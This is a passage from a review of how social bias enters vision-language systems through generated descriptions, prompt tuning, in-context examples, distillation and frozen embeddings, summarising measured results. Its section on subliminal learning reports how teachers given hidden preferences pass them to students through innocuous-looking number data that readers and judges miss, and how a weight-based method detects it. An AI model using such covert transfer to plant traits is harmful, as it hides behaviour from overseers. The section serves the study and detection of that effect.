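A stereotype in a description can do harm only if CLIP responds to the description's meaning. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to doubt that it does. Its method, WaffleCLIP, replaces GPT-3's descriptions with random words and characters, as in "A photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m". WaffleCLIP's average accuracy over eight datasets was 58.57%, compared with 58.56% for GPT-3's descriptions and 57.34% for a single plain prompt. Most of the gain over the plain prompt seems to come from averaging over several slightly different sentences, whatever they contain.

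The gain was also smaller than it first appeared. Menon and Vondrick reported a 4.5-point improvement on ImageNet, but they compared their method with prompts containing only the class name. When Roth and colleagues added "A photo of a" before the name, the improvement was 1.1 points for the same size of CLIP model.

Wrong descriptions can lower CLIP's accuracy. When Roth and colleagues gave each class the complete list of descriptions for some other class, accuracy fell to 55.03%, which is worse than using no descriptions. A stereotype is a description that is wrong for part of a class, so biased descriptions may also do harm.

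GPT-3's descriptions also changed more individual answers than random text did, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, even on datasets where random text gave higher accuracy. Two methods with the same average accuracy can therefore make different mistakes. The datasets covered subjects such as birds, food, satellite images and textures, so these experiments can't show whether the changed answers would affect some social groups more than others.

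In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024), Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues removed the averaging effect by using the class name in only one sentence and leaving it out of the descriptions. They chose up to five descriptions per class that best separated it from its closest rivals. This raised accuracy over the language model's own assignment of descriptions, from 61.99% to 62.57% on ImageNet and from 51.79% to 53.80% on a dataset of bird species. So the descriptions' meaning does help a little when they are selected well.

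The selection could add bias, because it relies on a few labelled photographs of each class. If the photographs of doctors showed mostly men and those of nurses mostly women, "wearing a tie" would look like a good way to tell the two apart, even if the language model had written balanced lists. Ma and colleagues didn't test classes of people, so this is only a possibility.

### Tuning a prompt on labelled images

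Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, replaced every word of the prompt except the class name with trained numbers. Their method, CoOp (short for Context Optimization), gives the text encoder the sequence

$$t_c=[v_1,v_2,\dots,v_M,w_c]$$

where $w_c$ stands for the ordinary word vectors of the class name and $v_1,\dots,v_M$ are the vectors to train. The text encoder turns this sequence into a vector for the class, and the softmax gives each class a probability $p(c\mid x)$, as in zero-shot classification. Training adjusts the vectors to minimise the cross-entropy loss over $n$ labelled images, where $c_i$ is the right class for image $x_i$:

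$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(c_i\mid x_i)$$

CoOp keeps both encoders and the vectors for the class names fixed. In the default version, all classes share 16 learned vectors of 512 entries each, so training changes only 8,192 numbers. Another version learns separate vectors for each class. With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp raised average accuracy over 11 datasets by about 15 points compared with hand-written prompts.

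The new source of bias is how images and labels are paired in the tuning data. If most of the blond people in that data are women, moving the text vector for "blond" towards images of women lowers the loss. This bias is harder to spot than the word "tuxedo" in a description because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, there is no clear way to tell which words the trained vectors correspond to. An auditor therefore has to look for it in the model's answers.

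Kim, Oh and Kwak (2025), in *GroupCoOp*, measured the effect on two tasks. The first was classifying hair colour in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. The second was separating waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a dataset in which bird type is correlated with a water or land background. They divided each dataset into four groups, such as blond men or landbirds on water. In the table, the number before each arrow is for a hand-written prompt and the number after it is for CoOp. Overall accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

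| Task and image encoder | Accuracy for the worst group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-50 | 74.0% → 44.3% | 81.9% → 95.2% |
| Hair colour, ViT-L/14 | 62.1% → 36.1% | 71.9% → 94.3% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 36.6% → 63.4% | 92.2% → 96.3% |
| Birds, ViT-L/14 | 25.7% → 76.8% | 87.3% → 97.2% |

For hair colour, tuning made the classifier much better overall but much worse for one group, very likely blond men, who are rare in CelebA. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have seen a clear improvement.

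On the bird images, tuning improved performance on the worst group, even though that tuning data is also skewed. Kim and colleagues had expected tuning to increase the bias, but CLIP with a hand-written prompt did so poorly on that group that even skewed examples helped. Biased tuning data therefore doesn't always widen a performance gap, because the result also depends on how large the gap was before tuning.

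The result on hair colour is not specific to learned prompts. A simple classifier trained on the ResNet-50 encoder's image vectors, with no text, scored 44.6% for the worst group and 95.4% overall, almost the same as CoOp. Both methods share the tuning data and a loss that rewards average accuracy. When the team instead trained a separate prompt for each group on balanced batches (a remedy covered in a later section), accuracy for the worst group reached 90.3%, which shows that the frozen image vectors contained enough information to do better.

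### Tuning a prompt on generated text alone

Khattak, Naeem and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Prompt with Text Only Supervision for Vision-Language Models*, trained prompt vectors without any images. Their method, ProText, pairs a short sentence such as "a photo of a cat" with longer descriptions of the same class by GPT-3. One copy of CLIP's text encoder processes the short sentence with trainable vectors added, and a second copy processes a description without them. Let $y$ be the vector for the short sentence, $g$ the vector for the description and $D$ the number of entries in each. The loss is

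$$L=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}(y_k-g_k)^2$$

Training changes only the added vectors, and both copies of the text encoder stay frozen. Training doesn't use the image encoder, which is needed only when someone uses the finished prompt.

ProText uses no labelled images, so the generated text is the only new source of bias. GPT-3 writes many descriptions of each class, and ProText's target is their average, because the mean of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest average squared distance from them. Menon and Vondrick's method averages descriptions in much the same way. A stereotype that recurs throughout GPT-3's descriptions would therefore remain in the target.

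The bias could also spread further than it does with plain averaging. Khattak and colleagues trained prompts on descriptions of some of the classes in each of 11 datasets, then tested them on the remaining classes. Average accuracy on those remaining classes rose from 74.2% to 77.0%. If GPT-3 described people in most professions as men, the learned prompts might apply some of that tendency to a profession GPT-3 had never described. Khattak and colleagues did not measure fairness, so it is unknown how strong this effect would be.

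Their experiments do show that the content of the tuning text matters, at least for a prompt trained to imitate that text. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 66.7% before tuning. It rose to 70.2% after tuning on GPT-3's descriptions, 68.5% with 80 standard templates, and 67.1% with descriptions from Alpaca, an open language model whose text was often noisy.

### Examples placed in the prompt

Prompts for multimodal language models can also contain worked examples, each an image with its caption or answer, followed by the new image. These examples don't change the model's weights. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested how the gender of the people in the examples affects six such models. They measured bias as the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, in percentage points.

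The effect was strongest when a model had to complete a sentence about someone at work with "his" or "her". Without examples, MiniCPM-o 2.6 had a gap of −27.5, meaning it made far more errors for women. After eight examples showing only women, the gap reversed to +27.2. In a version with two people in each picture, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight examples of men, compared with 9.7% after eight examples of women. Examples of one gender changed the gap mostly by increasing errors for the other.

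In captions of COCO images, the effect was much smaller. Switching between examples of men and examples of women changed each model's error rate for women by at most 1.46 points. When three of the models answered questions about pictures, the gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the examples matter only when the answer contains gendered words.

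The scoring probably explains some of the contrast. The pronoun test compares the probabilities of two words, so even a slight preference decides the answer. In captioning, a model can write "person", which counts as correct.

Image-text embeddings can also influence which examples a model receives. Xiang and colleagues used CLIP to pick the examples most similar to each new image from a pool of 538 images of men and 267 of women. With eight examples, Phi-3.5-vision had a gap of −2.25 when CLIP compared the new image with the pool's images, and −2.35 when CLIP compared it with the pool's captions. With random examples of men only, the gap was −1.88. Balancing the pool helped only partly, because the most similar examples can still be mostly of one gender.

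Ordinary quality checks would miss all of this. CLIPScore, which rates a caption by its CLIP similarity to the image, varied by at most 0.67 points for any model, with averages between 25 and 35.

### Finding the source of a biased answer

When a prompted system treats two groups differently, the cause could be the tuning data, the generated text or the frozen encoder. The evidence is strongest for tuning data, because the CelebA results changed a lot even though the encoders stayed the same.

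Some bias is in the image encoder, where no text prompt can remove it. Researchers can find it by switching off parts of the network and measuring what changes.

 

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) applies this method to CLIP's labels for 42 professions. Switching off four attention heads, which are small components of the network, lowered measured gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching off random heads in the same layers had no such effect. The reduction is only about 5%, so most of the bias lies outside these four heads. The method gave weaker and less consistent results for age.

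Bias can also depend on both the encoder and the tuning data. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites earlier research in which bias from pretraining affected a tuned vision model only if the tuning data was scarce or biased. Data for prompt tuning is often scarce. CoOp's developers, for example, used between one and 16 images per class.

No published study appears to isolate the social bias that comes from generated text. The wedding test comes close, but CLIP had a similar bias without the descriptions. *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (2024) has a more suitable design because it compares a language model's general descriptions of objects with its descriptions of the same objects in particular countries, but it covers geography, not gender or race.

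A direct test would keep the encoders, class names and photographs fixed and change only the descriptions of each occupation. Researchers could compare the language model's original text with the same text without gendered details, and with random words to account for the effect of averaging. If women's portraits received the label "doctor" less often with the original text than with either alternative, the likely cause would be the meaning of the generated descriptions.

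## Does distillation pass a teacher's bias to its student?

Developers mostly use distillation to train a small model (the student) that costs less to run than a large one (the teacher) but works nearly as well. Because the student learns partly from the teacher, it can acquire a bias that its own images and labels don't contain. If the teacher is the less biased of the two, the student can also become fairer than it would have been without the teacher.

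### What the student imitates

A student can match the teacher's output probabilities, match its internal representations, or train on text that the teacher wrote.

The probabilities being matched come from the raw scores that a classifier gives the classes. As in CLIP, the program divides the scores by a temperature $T$, and the softmax turns the results into a probability $p_j$ for each class $j$. In distillation, the developer chooses $T$.

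Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, give the loss that pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's as

$$L_{\text{match}}=-T^2\sum_j p_j^{\text{teacher}}\log p_j^{\text{student}}$$

The student usually trains on a weighted sum of this matching loss and the ordinary loss for the true labels. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the matching loss's smaller gradients at high temperatures.

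A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so the classes that the teacher rejected count for more. Suppose a teacher scores two portraits of doctors, one of a woman and one of a man, on the classes "doctor", "nurse" and "chef". With invented scores of 8, 4 and 0 for the woman and 8, 2 and 0 for the man, it gives "nurse" these probabilities:

| Temperature | Woman's portrait | Man's portrait |
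|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 24.5% | 16.4% |
| 40 | 33.2% | 32.1% |

The true label is "doctor" for both people, and the teacher classifies both correctly. A student trained only on labels gets the same target for the two portraits. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities also learns to give "nurse" a higher probability for the woman than for the man, and this effect is stronger at a temperature of 4 than at 1. At a temperature of 40, the teacher gives the three classes almost equal probabilities, which contain little information.

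To match representations, the student copies vectors from inside the teacher. If $f_t$ is the teacher's vector for an image and $f_s$ the student's, one common loss is

$$L_{\text{vector}}=\tfrac12\lVert f_t-r(f_s)\rVert^2$$

where $r$ is a small trained layer that gives the two vectors the same length. A contrastive version pulls the student's vector for an image towards the teacher's vector for the same image and away from its vectors for others.

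A perfect copy of an image-text embedding would have all of the original's associations, but an imperfect copy might lose some. If all vectors have length one, shifting an image's vector by a distance $e$ changes its cosine similarity with any text by at most $e$. A student whose image vectors were all within 0.004 of the teacher's would therefore keep at least half of the 0.016 "nurse" gap from the earlier invented example. But two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 0.45 apart, and at that distance the bound does not guarantee that any of the gap remains. The gap would still survive if the student's errors were unrelated to gender, since they would cancel out in the averages.

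Recaptioning trains a student model on text written by another model, the teacher. The student gets only words from the teacher, and a person can read them, but experiments described below show that reading them may not be enough to detect the teacher's bias.

### Captions that train an image model

The teacher can also be a text model that never processes an image. Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *TextTeacher*, use captions to improve ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which have no text encoder of their own. ImageNet has no captions, so a captioning model called CoCa writes one for each training image, and a language model shortens it to a few keywords. Training then works as follows:

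1. A frozen text encoder, BERT, turns the keywords for each image into a vector. The program computes these vectors once and rescales them so that a few directions don't dominate.
2. The image network turns the picture into a vector, from which one layer predicts the category.
3. A second layer, the text head, uses the same image vector to predict the keyword vector.
4. A contrastive loss like CLIP's trains that prediction to match the keywords for the same image.

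The full loss is

$$L=\lambda a L_{\text{text}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{class}}$$

where $\lambda$ is normally 0.5 and $a$ rescales the text loss so that both parts have a similar pull on the image network. After training, the developer discards the text encoder and the text head.

The method raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 to 2.7 percentage points for all 15 networks tested. When half of the training labels were deliberately wrong, a small network reached 71.6% accuracy with the method and 63.2% without it.

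The gain came from information in the captions that the labels lack. In a shorter training run, keywords gave 78.4% accuracy, while encoding only the category names gave 77.4%, no better than the 77.5% without any text. For a picture of someone at a stove, the added information could include a guess about the person's gender or job. The text also has a lasting effect on the network, since almost all of the gain remained when the text loss was removed halfway through training.

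Nauen and colleagues warn that biases in model-written captions could pass through the text vectors into the image model, where they may be hard to detect and audit. This effect is plausible, but they did not measure it, because their experiments tested accuracy rather than social bias. The finished classifier has no text encoder, so an auditor can't directly compute the association score $d$ between its image vectors and a phrase such as "a photo of a criminal". The captions are easier to check, and the team has published them. To measure the effect, researchers could train one copy of the network on the original captions and another on the captions with gendered words removed, then compare the two models' errors for men and women.

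### What students pick up besides answers

Ojha and colleagues found direct evidence that students inherit properties nobody set out to teach them. They compared distilled students with independent ones, which had the same design but learned from labels alone. In one experiment, a teacher trained on pictures with randomly altered colours gave a picture and its recoloured copy the same label 92.5% of the time. An independent student did so 71.3% of the time. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities reached 82.1%, even though it saw only pictures with normal colours during training. A student distilled from a teacher without the colour training reached 74.0%, so most of the improvement came from the teacher's colour training.

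A simple classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes a score $W\cdot x+b$ for an input $x$ with $m$ entries, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Labels fix only the sign of each score, which leaves many possible boundaries between "yes" and "no". A student that matches the teacher's scores must instead satisfy

$$W_s\cdot x_i+b_s=W_t\cdot x_i+b_t$$

for every training input $x_i$, where $s$ stands for the student and $t$ for the teacher. With $m+1$ inputs in general position, the only solution is $W_s=W_t$ and $b_s=b_t$. The student then copies the teacher everywhere, including on kinds of input that were missing from its own training.

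Deep networks copy their teachers less exactly, but the effect remains. When a teacher had learned from both grey and coloured images of handwritten digits, a student distilled only on grey ones classified 91.8% of the coloured digits correctly, compared with 72.9% for a student trained without the teacher. A student could learn a teacher's mistakes about a group of people in the same way, even if the student's training data contain nobody from that group.

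Students inherited much less of their teacher's weakness to altered pictures when the two networks had very different designs. Pictures altered to fool a VGG19 teacher also fooled a smaller VGG11 network 62% of the time when it was trained independently and 70% to 80% of the time when it was distilled. With a transformer as teacher and a convolutional network (an older design) as student, the rates were all between 21% and 24%. Social bias might also pass less easily between networks of different designs, but the team tested it only with a teacher and student of the same design.

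### Can an unfair teacher spoil a fair student?

In that test, two small networks classified the gender of faces from FairFace. The teacher's training set had 4,000 faces from each of six racial groups and none from the seventh, which the paper calls Race 3. The student's training set had 3,850 faces, more than half of them from Race 3. This mix was chosen so that a student trained without the teacher would be about equally accurate for every group.

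The teacher was more accurate than the student overall but relatively poor on Race 3. The student was roughly fair before it trained on its own faces while also matching the teacher's probabilities. This training raised its overall accuracy, but the smaller gain on Race 3 made it unfair.

The student had a performance gap on Race 3 even though its own training set included plenty of those faces. This gap is not an association bias, though, and the researchers made the teacher's data as lopsided as possible for one group. Accuracy on Race 3 also rose by less rather than falling, so the student may have received less useful help with those faces.

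Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, found that distillation made students fairer. In one experiment, their models classified people in CelebA photographs as smiling or not smiling. The researchers compared people labelled "young" with everyone else, who made up 22% of the training images. They used two measures of fairness, for which zero is the best score. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the groups in how often the model predicts "smiling". The equalized odds difference is the larger of the gaps in how often it correctly identifies smiles and how often it predicts smiles that aren't there.

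| Model | Accuracy | Equalized odds difference | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 93.1% | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| Student trained alone | 92.0% | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| Distilled, temperature 1 | 92.1% | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Distilled, temperature 5 | 92.3% | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| Distilled, temperature 10 | 92.6% | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Higher distillation temperatures made the student fairer on both measures, and fairer than the teacher on demographic parity. On a dataset of hateful posts, a distilled text model was fairer than its teacher on both measures for gender. At a temperature of 9, its equalized odds difference was 1.3, compared with 1.6 for the teacher and 4.8 for a student trained without a teacher.

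A student with a smaller demographic parity difference than its teacher isn't always a better model, because even a perfectly accurate model can violate demographic parity, as in the earlier illness example. In a third experiment, with artificial pictures of coloured shapes, the teacher was 100% accurate and had a demographic parity difference of 3.6. A distilled student had a smaller difference, 3.1, but was only 92.8% accurate.

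### How both results can hold

Another experiment by Mohammadshahi and Ioannou suggests an explanation. They compared a distilled student with its teacher and with a student trained without a teacher, and counted how many of ImageNet's thousand categories had significantly different accuracy relative to each model's overall accuracy. At a distillation temperature of 2, the distilled student differed from its teacher in 314 categories and from the other student in 77. At a temperature of 10, it differed from its teacher in 86 and from the other student in 408. Their test would flag about 50 categories by chance, so at the higher temperature the distilled student's strengths and weaknesses were close to its teacher's.

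A higher temperature makes the student follow the teacher more closely, as long as the teacher's answers are still informative. Whether that makes the student fairer depends on the teacher. Following the teacher helped on CelebA, where the teacher was fairer than a student trained alone, and did harm on FairFace, where the teacher was less fair. If this explanation is right, raising the temperature within that range in the FairFace experiment would have widened the gap for Race 3, but neither study tested this.

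The explanation doesn't account for students that become fairer than their teachers, and the trend towards fairness did not hold at temperatures of 20 to 40. None of these experiments distilled one image-text encoder into another. But they do show that a developer can't predict distillation's effect on fairness without comparing the teacher with a student trained without distillation.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

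In all the cases so far, the teacher's answers concern the same subject as its bias. In subliminal learning, a preference passes from teacher to student through data unrelated to that preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) credits Cloud and colleagues with first showing the effect, in 2025. In the usual experiment, researchers instruct a language model to love owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trains on those numbers and then names owls more often as its favourite animal.

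Two studies from November 2026 extend this to models that accept images. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) first trained a teacher to choose a particular animal whenever it picked between two pictures. A control teacher, made from the same base model, chose that animal half the time. Both teachers then counted coloured shapes in simple images and wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count, such as 25 to 49 for four shapes. The researchers kept 8,000 images for which both teachers had followed the rules, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on each teacher's numbers.

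The largest effect across four models, six animals and two ways of generating the numbers was for pandas. The student of the teacher biased toward pandas chose the panda from six animals in 40.4% of trials, compared with 30.5% for the control student, a difference of 9.9 percentage points. When the same teacher sampled its numbers according to their probabilities, instead of always writing the most probable one, the effect fell to 1.6 points.

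The researchers also tested five facial attributes: beards, headwear, opaque glasses, open mouths and a lot of hair. In one model the differences ranged from 1.3 to 3.5 points, and some were not clearly different from zero. These tests come closest to measuring social bias, since a preference for beards is in effect a preference for men. But the faces were synthetic, and the researchers had deliberately trained the preference into the teacher.

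Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, looked for a change in how students represent images. Their teachers were copies of Qwen3-VL-8B with an instruction to love one of 35 topics, including animals, colours, patterns and art styles. Each student trained on 100,000 number sequences and no images. The team then measured how far the student's representations of 160 unrelated pictures had moved towards the topic. Let $\bar h_{\text{base}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{student}}$ be the average vectors for those pictures before and after training, and let $g$ be the vector from the average picture of other things to the average picture of the topic. The shift is

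$$\Delta=\frac{(\bar h_{\text{student}}-\bar h_{\text{base}})\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 would mean that unrelated pictures had moved the whole distance towards the topic. The shift was positive in 53 of 56 students. It averaged 5.4% of the distance for animals and colours, and 24% for patterns.

The shift was about as large when the teacher was told to hate the topic. A student's written answers could also reflect the topic without the attitude. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-hating teachers named a cat 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The result varied by topic, and students of teachers that hated the colour crimson rarely called it their favourite.

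The vision encoder did not change in this experiment. The shift arose in the language model's layers, which process the encoder's output, so the result doesn't show that a contrastive encoder such as CLIP's would behave the same way.

### Why unrelated data can work

Hatami and colleagues explain the effect with an argument about small changes in a model's weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the shared base model and $\theta_0+\varepsilon u$ those of the teacher, where $u$ is a direction of length one and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change that created the preference. If training on the numbers changes the student's weights by $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

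$$\lVert\delta-\varepsilon u\rVert^2-\varepsilon^2=\lVert\delta\rVert^2-2\varepsilon\,\delta\cdot u$$

This is negative if $\delta\cdot u$ is positive and $\delta$ is small enough, and the student then moves closer to the teacher.

A simplified case shows why $\delta\cdot u$ would be positive. Suppose the student learns to match the teacher's raw scores on the number task, with half the squared difference as its loss. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each score, measured at $\theta_0$. For small $\varepsilon$, the teacher's scores differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon Ju$. One training step of size $\eta$ then gives

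$$\delta=\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}Ju\qquad\text{so}\qquad\delta\cdot u=\eta\varepsilon\lVert Ju\rVert^2\ge0$$

This result does not depend on the task's subject. If the preference for pandas grows along $u$, any movement in that direction also strengthens it in the student.

The argument is a first-order approximation that ignores how $J$ changes during training. The student's update also has a part at right angles to $u$, which can raise or lower the preference. The students in the experiment learned from written numbers, which are a noisier signal than raw scores. The argument therefore shows only that transfer can happen. When Hatami and colleagues restricted training to the language model's first layer, the panda student chose pandas 2.6 points less often than its control.

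### Limits of the subliminal results

The derivation uses the same $\theta_0$ and $J$ for teacher and student, which requires a shared base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary unless training on similar data gives two networks similar internal structures. That exception may be real, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between small language models with different starting weights, training data orders and sizes. A shared base makes transfer more consistent but isn't strictly necessary.

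The training method may matter more. Both November studies used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect disappears when training changes all the weights. If that holds generally, the effect may pose little risk to a developer who distils a whole encoder. Results also vary between models. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), teachers that were instructed to have a preference, like those of Amjith and colleagues, passed it on to a meaningful degree in only one of four models.

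Neither November study tested a social bias that a model had learned naturally from its data. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) examines stereotypes about race, gender, religion and class in text-only models, but its researchers induced them deliberately. A natural bias could be weaker than a preference that makes a teacher choose pandas almost every time. The student could also already have the bias if it shares a base model with the teacher.

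An association bias also differs from the preferences in these experiments because it links two concepts, while a student that shifts towards cats has learned only one. Students often learned the topic without the teacher's attitude towards it, so they might also fail to learn a link between two concepts.

### What reading the training text can miss

An auditor can read model-written captions and find slurs, invented jobs and descriptions that mention looks only for women. Reading doesn't reveal the bias when a student learns by matching the teacher's probabilities or vectors. In the hypothetical example of the two doctors, the images and labels have no faults, and the bias is in the probability the teacher gives to a wrong answer.

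Subliminal learning suggests that reading the training data can fail to reveal a teacher's bias even when the student trains only on text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes such data as showing little or no trace of the bias to a human reader or a language model judge. In an example from Hatami and colleagues, the biased teacher responded to a picture of four shapes with "34 38 40 42 44 47 49 32" and the control teacher with "34 48 25 42 27 33 45 32". Both answers follow the rules, and neither has any visible connection with an animal. Across a full set of examples, the two teachers used each number about equally often, so counting the numbers wouldn't have exposed the preference either.

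Software can nevertheless sometimes recover this information from the data. Amjith and colleagues report that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* identified a teacher's trait from its training data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data. Their own method, the weight lens, doesn't need the data. It measures how strongly the changes that training made to the student's weights point towards the base model's representation of each candidate word. Out of 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the hidden topic first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them.

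The weight lens requires the base model and the student's weights, and it searches for single concepts. It might detect "cat", but the team didn't test whether it could detect a link between women and nursing.

Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that developers often don't release the data they used for distillation, so sometimes there is no text to read. They also note that a distilled model can match its teacher on ordinary tasks but differ in truthfulness and ethical judgement. Auditing the teacher therefore can't replace testing the student. The most informative comparison includes the teacher, the distilled student and the student's network trained without the teacher, all tested on the same groups of people. If the teacher and the distilled student share a bias that the third model lacks, distillation is the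 likely source.

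## Does bias in an embedding reach the tasks built on it?

Whether bias in an embedding reaches a task depends mainly on how much training comes between them. A program that compares images with texts directly uses only the similarities between their embeddings, so any association in the embedding can affect its results. If a developer adds trained layers on top of the embedding, or fine-tunes the whole model on new data, the system learns other patterns, which may outweigh the ones it started with.

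Two studies from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions. Ghate and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.83 between bias in an embedding and bias in zero-shot retrieval. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos and colleagues built question-answering and captioning systems on CLIP and found no consistent link between bias in the original models and bias in the finished systems. Both results can be right because the studies tested different uses and their correlations compare different things.

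### From a face to the tone of the words it retrieves

Ghate and colleagues tested two sizes of CLIP and BLIP-2, an image-text model from Salesforce, on six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. One of their experiments works like this:

1. The researchers take 1,000 face images from one group, such as Black women. Most are computer-generated blends of two people from that group, because the Chicago Face Database shows only 597 people in all.
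2. They put about 20,000 English words into neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy." People had already rated each word's valence, which means how pleasant or unpleasant it is.
3. For each face, they compute the association score $d$ from its similarity to the 25 most pleasant and the 25 most unpleasant words. A positive score means the face lies closer to the pleasant ones.
4. The same face then serves as a search query. The model returns the 500 sentences with the highest cosine similarity, and the researchers average the valence of their words.
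5. They rank the 1,000 faces twice, by association score and by the average valence of the retrieved words, and compare the two rankings.

The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. If face $i$ has rank $r_i$ in one list and $s_i$ in the other, and there are $n$ faces and no ties, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-s_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The value is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. In this experiment it averaged 0.81 across models and groups.

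Other experiments use phrases such as "Black woman" to retrieve photographs, or test how often a pleasant or unpleasant picture retrieves the name of each group. Of the 114 analyses behind the overall figure, 72 test a link between a group and pleasantness or unpleasantness. The other 42 are baselines without social bias, such as tests of whether a pleasant photograph retrieves pleasant words.

In the face experiment, each correlation compares images within one group and one model. If every Black woman's face moved closer to the unpleasant words by the same amount, the rankings and the correlation would barely change. The figure of 0.83 therefore doesn't measure the share of bias that reaches the search results. Differences between groups appear in the association scores, which on a standardised scale averaged −1.43 for Black women, −1.31 for Black men, about 0.45 for White women and men,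 and 1.21 for Asian women.

### How much of the correlation is built in?

Both rankings come from the same cosine similarities, and the 50 words that determine a face's score are among those it can retrieve. A simple model shows how far this alone could produce the result. Let $v_y$ be the valence of word $y$, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that the similarity between face $x$ and the word is

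$$\cos(x,y)=c_x+\beta_x v_y+e_{xy}$$

Here $c_x$ is the face's average similarity to all words, $\beta_x$ is its lean towards pleasant ones, and $e_{xy}$ covers everything else about the word, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The 500 retrieved sentences are the top 2.5%. If valence and $e_{xy}$ both follow bell curves, the average valence of the retrieved words is about

$$\bar V_x\approx2.34\,\frac{\beta_x}{\sqrt{\beta_x^2+\sigma^2}}$$

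This rises with $\beta_x$. The association score does too, because its numerator is $\beta_x$ times a fixed difference in valence, plus chance variation from using only 50 words. If $\sigma$ is the same for every face, almost nothing except that chance variation can make the rankings disagree. The correlation is then almost certain to be high in any embedding where faces differ enough in $\beta_x$.

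Ghate and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the relationship can't be trivial, because it varies between groups that share the same embedding. When BLIP-2 retrieved photographs for phrases naming a group, the correlation was 0.86 for White women, 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. They suggest that the models represent Black and Asian men less consistently because they are mentioned less often in the training data.

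The reply shows that arithmetic doesn't fix the correlation's exact value, but part of the correlation is still built in. In the simple model, the correlation also falls when the items in a group differ little in $\beta_x$, because chance then has more influence on the ranking. A low correlation for Black men could therefore mean only that the phrases for them had similar scores. The baselines also support the objection. The correlations for general photographs and words, with no social groups involved, were 0.84 and 0.87, about the same as for faces.

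The result is still useful because it confirms that zero-shot retrieval has no step that removes an association, and that a score from 50 words predicts what a model retrieves from 20,000. Correlations were also stronger in the larger CLIP model (0.88 compared with 0.80 in one baseline), though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) compared language models' bias before and after giving them a task through a prompt, which changes no weights. Both times, they measured how much more often the model links a pronoun to an occupation when the pronoun is male. They argue that earlier studies may have missed a connection between the two biases by measuring them differently. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94 for every model, so the pattern across occupations stayed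 nearly the same. But for Llama 3 70B, the average size of the bias fell by more than half, from 22.0% to 9.9%, when the task came as a plain prompt.

Even when a model's weights are unchanged, an association in it may not affect its decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) gave eight recent language models Chilean surnames, some of them typical of the country's elite. When forced to guess, seven of the eight clearly linked elite surnames with high-status schools and universities more than they did common ones. The models then scored applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the surname, which made almost no difference to most models' scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points out of 100, but surnames had essentially no effect on its scores.

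Those applications contained relevant evidence that the models could use instead of the surname. A program that sorts portraits by their similarity to "a photo of a smart person" has no such evidence, so the text result gives little reason to think that bias won't affect direct comparisons of embeddings.

### A frozen encoder inside a larger system

Ramos and colleagues tested whether an encoder's bias survives inside a multimodal language model. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias from a set of 29 that differed in network design, dataset size and length of training. They connected each one to Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, through a small two-layer network. They trained only this network, first on 558,000 captioned images and then on questions and instructions about images, using the same data and settings for all ten systems.

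The researchers measured bias in each CLIP model by the gap between groups in how often it found an image's correct caption, and by how unevenly it retrieved faces for neutral descriptions. For the finished systems, they measured gaps in the quality of answers and captions, along with directional bias amplification and LIC, the caption measure described earlier. Combining these measures with attributes such as gender and skin tone gave 28 correlation studies, each with one data point per model.

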